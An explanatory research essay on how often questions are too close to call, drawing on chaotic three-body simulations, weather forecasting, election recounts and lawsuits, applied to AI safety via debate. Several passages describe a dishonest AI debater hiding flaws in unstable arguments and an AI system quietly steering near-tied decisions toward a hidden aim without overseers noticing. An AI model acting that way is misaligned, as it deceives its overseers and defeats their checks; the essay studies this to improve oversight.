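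About 37% of the starting points were regular, meaning that nearby starting points mostly led to the same outcome (the same body escaped in more than two thirds of the simulations from the 12 nearest points). From regular points, the group usually broke up after a single close encounter, before errors had much time to grow. The regular share ranged from 28% to 84% in other setups. Many individual questions about the three-body problem are therefore easy despite the chaos, and a few extra simulations from nearby starting points show which ones.

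The rest of the map is a mixture at every scale. Trani and colleagues magnified an apparently chaotic patch about 6 billion times and kept finding regular stripes. They still found stripes after magnifying it by another factor of 2 × 10⁴¹, when neighbouring starting points were closer together than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Physicists do not expect current theories to work below that length. The result is about Newton's equations, since the simulations treated the bodies as points and left out collisions and relativity.

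Boekholt and colleagues measured how much precision such systems demand. They released three equal masses from rest in 1,212 different arrangements, ran each simulation until one body escaped, and then ran it backwards. With perfect arithmetic, the bodies would return to where they had started. When they did not, rounding errors had grown large enough to put the simulation on a different path. Earlier researchers had found that about half of such simulations failed this test and thought that more computing time would not help. Boekholt and colleagues showed that precision does help, but extremely slowly. The failing share falls as the precision to the power 0.029:

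| Error allowed in the calculation | Simulations that fail to return |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ (ordinary computer arithmetic) | 49% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 19% |
| 10⁻⁵¹ | 5% |
| 10⁻⁷⁰ | 1.3% |

Halving the share requires about 24 billion times the precision. The third row applies to three black holes of a million solar masses each, about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart. A parsec is about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths, so up to 5% of these systems would need positions specified more finely than the Planck length. Boekholt and colleagues call them fundamentally unpredictable.

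That conclusion covers only systems with no overall rotation, and the exponent may differ for others. It also concerns the whole path rather than the identity of the escaping body, which a random guess gets right one time in three. In practice, the limit comes much earlier because astronomers' measurements are far less precise than any figure in the table.

### The weather after two weeks

For the atmosphere, the simple formula overestimates how far ahead we can forecast, because errors in small features such as gusts and clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems. Suppose an error takes 7 days to spread from medium-sized features to the largest ones, 3.5 days to spread from smaller features to medium-sized ones, and half as long at each further step down. Measuring ever smaller features then extends the forecast to 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … days, which never exceeds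 14. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made an argument of this kind in 1969. The usual limit of about two weeks for a detailed forecast comes from earlier work by Jule Charney and colleagues, according to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025).

That paper also challenges the limit. It reports that, with better starting conditions, an AI weather model could reproduce past weather with some skill for at least 33 days. But the researchers found those conditions by adjusting them until the model's run matched the weather that had occurred. A forecaster can't do this in advance, so the result shows only that good starting conditions exist. The same conditions also improved a second AI model's forecasts, though by less, so some of the gain came from better estimates of the weather and some from compensating for the first model's faults.

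Small disturbances may also grow more slowly in AI models than in the real atmosphere. When researchers introduced tiny disturbances into several earlier models, including Aurora, the forecasts diverged more slowly than the butterfly effect requires. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examined four newer models and concluded that AI models still need better physical constraints. A model that smooths out small errors can make excellent forecasts for next week, but it is a poor tool for measuring how far ahead forecasting is possible.

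Forecasts have improved within the limit, including those of hurricane tracks. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, AFP (2026) reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that in the season up to 6 September its five-day track forecasts were up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones.

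Suppose a five-day storm forecast has a typical error of 100 miles to either side, and a new model cuts this to 70. If the forecast puts the storm 150 miles west of a city, the chance that it passes to the east falls from 7% to 2%. If the forecast puts it 20 miles west, that chance falls only from 42% to 39%. The better model leaves fewer questions close, but those that are still close remain almost as uncertain as before.

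### Why time steps do not make a stable argument

The natural way to argue about a simulation is to divide it into time steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how to do this for any calculation. The prover claims that the first and second halves are both correct, then divides the disputed half again, until a single step is left. Each division needs both halves to be correct, so its sensitivity ρ is 2. A simulation of about a million steps takes 20 divisions, so a challenger who cannot tell which half is wrong would need about 2²⁰, or a million, random debates to have a good chance of finding one false step.

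One debate is enough if both debaters can rerun the program, just as it is whenever the prover writes out a whole argument that the challenger can check. It takes twenty comparisons to find the first step where the debaters' runs differ, and the judge then checks that step. This way, a debate can settle what a program outputs, however chaotic the system it simulates.

What the real stars will do is a different question from what the program will output, because the program starts from measured positions. Suppose errors double at each of 40 time steps, and the prover must give one star's final position to within the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Its claim about the step before must be accurate to half that distance, the one before that to a quarter, and so on. Its claim about the starting position must be accurate to about 14 centimetres, and no judge can check the position of a star's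 centre that precisely.

A dishonest prover can exploit this by moving one star by less than the measurement error and calculating every later step correctly. The debate can then cover the whole simulation without exposing a mistake. A dishonest challenger can attack a true claim in the same way, by proposing a starting point that fits the measurements equally well but leads to a different outcome.

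Vaguer sub-claims do not help. If the prover claims only that the lightest star is on the left after step 20, the claim is easy to check but may leave all three outcomes possible. Running many simulations does not produce independent evidence either, because they all start from the same measurements.

However, an honest counterexample from the challenger is useful. To show that a question is too close to call, the challenger needs only one starting point within the measurement error from which a different star escapes, and the judge can check it with a single simulation. If the prover runs 1,000 simulations from random starting points within the measurement error and the same star escapes each time, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of those starting points have another outcome. In regular regions, the same star often does escape each time. Debaters could therefore argue about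 whether the measurements settle the outcome before arguing about what it is.

### Odds and averages

Chaotic systems can have very predictable statistics. Trani and colleagues repeated the simulations in the most magnified patch of their original map with an error tolerance 17 orders of magnitude stricter. Many individual outcomes changed, and the regular share rose from 13% to 18%. But the lightest body escaped in 58.2% of the precise runs and 58.3% of the ordinary ones, and the shares for the other two bodies differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Boekholt and colleagues similarly found no detectable difference in how long their systems lasted overall between calculations with errors of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷⁰.

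According to Sommerer, a computed path in a chaotic system stays close to a real path that starts from a slightly different point. A large collection of computed paths can therefore be a fair sample of the real ones, even though individual paths may be wrong for their intended starting points. Boekholt and colleagues caution that for groups of stars this conclusion rests mostly on experience with particular systems and lacks a sound theoretical basis.

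Each of these close questions has a more stable counterpart:

| Small errors can flip the answer | Small errors hardly matter |
|---|---|
| Which of these three stars will escape? | How often does the lightest star escape from starting points like these? |
| Will it rain in Paris on this date next year? | On how many days does it usually rain in Paris in that month? |
| Will the storm pass east or west of the city? | How likely is the storm to come within 100 miles of it? |

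Suppose a prover claims that the lightest body escapes at least 40% of the time, and publishes a million runs with 430,000 reported escapes. If the claim is false, at least 30,000 of those escapes must be wrong, so a judge who reruns 42 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding an error. The judge has to use the same program and rounding as the prover, because another program may give a different outcome from the same starting point. A judge with a different program can ignore the published runs and do about 2,900 new ones.

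Odds can still be wrong if they rest on wrong assumptions. A standard statistical theory, which assumes that chaos thoroughly mixes the possible outcomes, predicted that the heaviest body would escape 11% of the time, but it escaped 27% of the time in Trani and colleagues' simulations. The theory leaves out the regular regions, where heavier bodies escape more often than it predicts. Debaters could easily expose this error, since about 60 simulations are enough to tell 11% from 27%.

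Two outcomes can also have similar odds. The body of middle mass escaped in 30% of runs and the heaviest in 27%, so a small sample could put them in the wrong order. About 6,800 runs would be enough to determine which escapes more often, and a simulation, unlike an election, is easy to repeat. The answer would hold only for those masses and that starting distance.

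## How common knife-edge questions are

The share of questions that are knife-edge depends on how many cases lie near the threshold and how accurately people can measure them. A simple estimate usually gives a few percent or less. But the questions people argue about are closer to the threshold than average, and a long argument contains many questions, any of which might be knife-edge.

### A first estimate

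Suppose a quantity varies from case to case and analysts can measure it to within ε. A case is too close to call if the quantity lies within ε of the threshold on either side, which is a strip of width 2ε. If cases are spread fairly evenly across the strip, then

share of close cases ≈ 2ε × density of cases at the threshold

where the density is the share of cases per unit of the quantity. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the threshold, the density there is about 0.4. With ε = 0.05, the share is 2 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4%.

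The share is smaller if most cases lie well to one side:

| Distance from the average case to the threshold | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 4% | 16% |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5% | 2.4% | 10% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

Analysts still get many of the close cases right. If their errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the threshold is at the centre, they get about 1.6% of all cases wrong, and about four fifths of those lie inside the strip.

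### The same rule in other fields

In 1988 the computer scientist James Demmel used this reasoning to work out how often a numerical problem is hard. Two linear equations in two unknowns describe two lines, and they have no single solution if the lines are parallel. If the lines are nearly parallel, a solution exists but is very sensitive to errors. When they cross at an angle of 1°, a small error in one line's position moves the crossing point about 57 times as far. If the directions are random, 1.1% of pairs are within 1° of parallel and 0.11% are within 0.1°.

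Demmel proved a similar result for large systems of equations. The chance that a random system magnifies errors more than x times falls in proportion to 1/x when x is large. If the numbers are complex, with a real and an imaginary part, it falls in proportion to 1/x², because a system is unsolvable only when both parts of its determinant are zero. Similarly, if a conclusion has a backup, so that it is in doubt only when two independent quantities are both within 0.05 of their thresholds, the 4% drops to 0.16%.

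Statisticians who study classification, the sorting of cases into groups, treat the number of close cases as an assumption. The best rule for a yes-or-no case answers "yes" when the chance of a yes is above one half. A condition named after Alexandre Tsybakov, who developed it with Enno Mammen around 1999, says that the share of cases whose chance lies within t of one half is at most

C × t^α

for some constants C and α. (The share of uncertain starting points in a chaotic system follows a power law of the same form.) If the density of cases near one half is steady, α is 1, as in the simple estimate. A higher α means that cases thin out near one half, and an α of 0 allows any number of close cases.

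The value of α affects how much data it takes to learn a good rule. For simple kinds of rule, cutting by 90% the errors that a perfect rule would have avoided takes about 100 times as much data if α is 0, 32 times as much if α is 1, and little more than 10 times as much if α is very large.

### Why disputed questions are closer than average

These estimates apply to cases drawn without regard to their closeness, but the questions people argue about are seldom selected that way. The legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein made this point about lawsuits in 1984. A trial is expensive, so the two sides usually settle if they agree about who would win. They agree easily when a claim is far above or below the legal standard. Trials happen mostly when a claim is close enough to the standard for small errors to make both sides think they will win.

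Priest and Klein predicted that as these errors shrink, plaintiffs' share of trial wins approaches half, wherever the legal standard lies. Suppose the strength of claims follows a bell curve and the standard is one standard deviation above the average, so only 16% of claims meet it. If only claims within 0.2 standard deviations of the standard go to trial, plaintiffs win 45% of trials. If only those within 0.05 do, plaintiffs win 49%.

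Later tests gave this prediction mixed support. In 1990 Theodore Eisenberg rejected a general 50% win rate for American federal cases, but in 1995 Joel Waldfogel found that trial rates and win rates were related as the model predicts. In a US government survey of state courts in 2005, plaintiffs won about two thirds of contract trials and less than a quarter of medical malpractice trials. Win rates may differ from 50% because the two sides often have different amounts at stake, or because one side knows more than the other. Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that any win rate is possible in the second case. The 50% rule therefore fails as a general law, but the weaker claim that tried cases are closer than settled ones is much easier to believe.

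The same selection would affect AI debates if people used them only for questions they could not answer with less effort. Suppose 4% of questions are close, and a quick check by one AI system settles 95% of the clear questions but only 10% of the close ones. Then 43% of the questions left for debate would be close.

Optimising also produces close questions. A regulator might tighten a pollution limit in equal steps whose net gains are 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3. It should stop after the fifth step. If each gain is uncertain by 2, only the fifth and sixth steps could be either gains or losses, but those are the steps people will argue about once the limit is roughly right. Getting either one wrong loses 1, compared with a total gain of 25.

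Fixed cutoffs produce close cases in a similar way. If a medicine adds 0.75 QALYs and the cutoff is £35,000 per QALY, the company can charge up to £26,250 more than the cost of current care. Charging the full amount turns an easy approval into a close one, since the medicine would miss the cutoff if its true gain were 0.74 QALYs. Researchers likewise try not to recruit more patients than a trial needs. If a trial has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, its expected result is only 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff for significance, and about 11% of such trials land within 0.2 standard errors of that cutoff. With twice as many patients, only about 2% would. This is one reason so many trials have a low fragility index.

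A dishonest party can also pick knife-edge questions on purpose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee against false claims holds on average over many questions, so someone who chooses the question can look for one where it fails.

An AI system could exploit close calls without winning any false arguments. Suppose it makes 1,000 purchasing decisions, 40 of them nearly tied, and settles all 40 in favour of one supplier. Each choice is defensible. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda, calls this the exploitable search problem and proposes looking for methods that force a system to choose at random with respect to any hidden aim. If each tie were equally likely to go either way, all 40 would favour that supplier by chance about once in a trillion times. But an overseer would notice the pattern only if they thought to check the suppliers.

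### How often recounts reverse American elections

Elections are a good place to measure how common knife-edge questions are because officials count the votes in all of them, close or not. The electoral reform group FairVote has collected data on every statewide general election in the United States since 2000, including votes on judges and ballot measures. Otis and Williams (2026), in *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2025*, found 37 complete recounts among 7,437 elections, or one in 201. Three of the recounts reversed the result, or about one in 2,500 elections.

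An earlier edition, FairVote's *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2023*, gives details of the three reversals:

| Election | First count | After the recount | Shift in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington governor, 2004 | Republican by 261 | Democrat by 129 | 390 |
| Vermont auditor, 2006 | Republican by 137 | Democrat by 102 | 239 |
| Minnesota US senator, 2008 | Republican by 215 | Democrat by 225 | 440 |

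In all three first counts, the margin was at most 0.06% of the votes for the top two candidates. The average recount in the 2000–2023 data shifted the margin by 551 votes, or 0.03%. Recounts more often widened the lead than narrowed it.

We can test the simple estimate against these figures. In the earlier edition, 15 of the 36 recounted elections had an initial margin within 0.1%. If those 15 were spread evenly between 0 and 0.1%, about 4.5 of them had margins below the average shift of 0.03%. If half of all shifts favour the runner-up, we should expect about two reversals, and there were three. With so few reversals, we can't say much more than that the estimate is about right.

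One in 2,500 is a low estimate of how often an election is too close to call. Many recounts stop early because the losing candidate concedes, so the total leaves them out. A recount that confirms the first result also doesn't prove that result was right. FairVote counts Florida in 2000 among the recounts that changed nothing, although a later review of all rejected ballots put Gore narrowly ahead.

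The data also leave out primaries and almost all district elections, which have fewer voters, so a single mistake can matter more. The recount in Vermont, a small state, moved the margin by 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.01 in Washington and 0.02 in Minnesota. *Ohio district misplaces 2,500 votes, recount leads to different result* (Gunn, 2026) reports that officials added more than 2,500 omitted ballots nearly a month after the 3 November 2026 election, which reversed the result of a state House race. Errors that large do not fit a bell curve based on ordinary miscounts.

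A presidential election consists of 51 contests, one for each state and one for Washington, DC. FairVote considers a recount necessary only when the margin is within 0.1%, which happened about once in 460 statewide elections. At that rate, a presidential election should include such a contest about once every nine elections, or 36 years. FairVote estimates that a single national vote would be that close once every 1,840 years. However, a close state matters only if it decides the presidency, as Florida did.

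### Close steps in long arguments

Long arguments resemble presidential elections in this respect. Suppose 2% of sub-questions are close, independently of one another. The chance that an argument contains at least one close sub-question is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ for n sub-questions:

| Sub-questions | Chance of at least one close one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

Whether this is a problem depends on how the sub-claims combine. If the conclusion needs all 50 sub-claims to be true, one close sub-claim is enough to put it in doubt. If the debaters do no better than guess on close sub-claims, they get at least one wrong about 39% of the time. If the conclusion only needs a majority of the sub-claims to be true, and that majority is comfortable, one close sub-claim hardly matters.

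An honest prover can also choose among arguments. If there are three separate arguments for the same answer, each with 50 necessary steps, the chance that at least one has no close step is 74%, compared with 36% for a single argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require only one stable argument, so counting the close steps in the first argument that comes to mind can make a question look harder than it is. But the arguments must be separate, and having three does not help if they all depend on the same close call about how to interpret the question.

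### The dispute over stable arguments

Debate researchers disagree about how often a question has an argument that judges can trust. Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument.

Their direct evidence came from a handful of physics questions, which is weak support for a claim about important decisions in general. The gap between what experts know and what they can explain to a layperson is better support, since it clearly exists outside physics. They thought researchers could identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or learn to trust what AI systems have picked up from data without verifying each answer through debate.

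Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect sensitivity to be low when the answer depends on many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and legal arguments. They suggest, optimistically, that all relevant problems might fall into two classes. The first is mathematical proofs and similar arguments, which depend on every step, so debaters could write them in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The second is scientific claims based on noisy evidence, which do not depend on every detail, so prover-estimator debate could handle them.

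Legal arguments may not belong in the second class. A negligence claim fails unless the plaintiff proves duty, breach of that duty, causation and harm. That is a sensitivity of only 4, which is manageable. But if Priest and Klein are right about which cases go to trial, at least one of the four is often close in the cases that courts decide. Similarly, hundreds of studies may support a settled scientific finding, but few people need a debate about it. When a scientific question is in dispute, it may be because the studies are few or evenly split.

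In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes acknowledged that the problem may be rarer than the 2020 experiments suggested. She wrote that debaters may usually have a compact and stable argument for anything they know, and that counterexamples are easy to give but perhaps uncommon. One counterexample, which she credited to Christiano, is a system that learns to translate a language without ever seeing translated text. It may know what a sentence means but have no short argument that a person could check. She added that an argument has to be compact as well as stable, and that the two properties trade off against each other. Brown-Cohen and Irving say in the post that their paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

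AISI expects most practical computations to include at least one unstable point. Its example is an argument that first spells out what a question means and then presents many pieces of evidence. If the debaters get the meaning wrong, the evidence is about a different question. For example, they might interpret "does the treatment work?" as "does it reduce deaths within a year?" and then count papers that address only the second question.

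One such point does not add very many debates under the corrected definition of stability. If the conclusion needs both the interpretation to be right and a majority of 66 out of 99 papers, ρ is 1 + 3.9 = 4.9. Over three levels of the same kind, about 116 debates are needed, compared with 59 without the extra step. Everyone knows where the weak point is, so the challenger can question it often. AISI was writing about the older definition, which was stricter about such steps.

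The problem is much worse if the interpretation is itself a close call, because extra debates cannot help a judge who sees both readings as equally reasonable. AISI notes that the theory assumes everyone knows which parts of a computation are unstable, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. AISI suspects that accidental mistakes in these parts do less harm than deliberate ones, and asks researchers to prove that a system needs less stability if it only has to avoid deliberate mistakes. Picking between two interpretations at random is probably less harmful than picking one to get a particular outcome, but a judge who sees only the chosen interpretation may be unable to tell how it was picked.

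AISI also suggests aiming for honesty rather than correctness. Current theorems guarantee nothing about questions that have no perfect answer, so a debate on one could end with any answer. A theorem about honesty would instead guarantee that the debate returns the system's best guess. AISI offers only a first attempt at defining honesty, so it is too early to know whether this would work for knife-edge questions.

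### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have measured how many real debate questions are knife-edge, or how many have a stable argument. Most debate experiments could not measure this because their questions have clear answers by design. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used 100 items on little-known scientific and technological developments, each with one correct and one incorrect statement for debaters to defend. Experimenters need to know the right answer to test whether debate helps a judge, so they leave out questions on which experts are evenly split.

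*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train AI systems with prover-estimator debate, but it does not show how common knife-edge questions are. The experiments used small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities were near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

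The questions had known answers that an ordinary reader could find, so this is not evidence that they were close. An estimator outputs 50% both when the evidence is balanced and when it can't assess the question. Guan and Hou did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, and they kept the debates shallow to save computing power. They describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale, but they also list the size of the models among their limitations. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. Stronger models would have to fail in the same way before we could accept the structural explanation.

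In the 2025 discussion, Irving said more broadly that experiments since the original debate paper had been too underpowered to detect the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply, and a standard of getting the right answer very reliably. She noted that experiments looking for a small average improvement need many examples, so each example has to be cheap and shallow.

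Several proposed datasets would help with parts of the problem. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for a collection of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully hide its flaws. It also calls for a benchmark for research advice, where answers cannot simply be checked, and for realistic problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. AISI's agenda on complexity theory includes the questions of which topics have independent evidence and how to test for it.

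Jacob Pfau proposed questions of the form "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics doesn't settle the question, and the honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau thought this a good test of how often stable arguments exist because it is unclear what independent evidence would look like. The arguments may be finely balanced, but each question has a definite answer, so experimenters could score the debates.

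To measure how common knife-edge questions are, researchers would have to sample the questions people bring to AI systems and estimate the margin and the error for each. If the true share were 4%, they would need about 370 questions to estimate it to within two percentage points. Collections of deliberately hard questions wouldn't show how common they are, though they would show how well a protocol handles them.

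Error is hard to estimate when a question has no numerical scale. One rough substitute is to reword the question without changing its meaning and see whether the answer changes. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) used this test to study whether language models can tell which conditions an automated checker could verify. When the rewording came from fixed templates, Anthropic's Opus changed its answer on 33% of contested items but only 5% of items a panel of models had agreed on. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 7%. The results varied with the method of rewording.

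If those rates carried over to debate questions and Opus changed its answer on 8% of a large sample, about 11% of the questions would probably be contested. The rates might not carry over, and a model can give the same wrong answer to every version of a question. But the test needs no debates or human judges, so it would be an easy way to get a first estimate.
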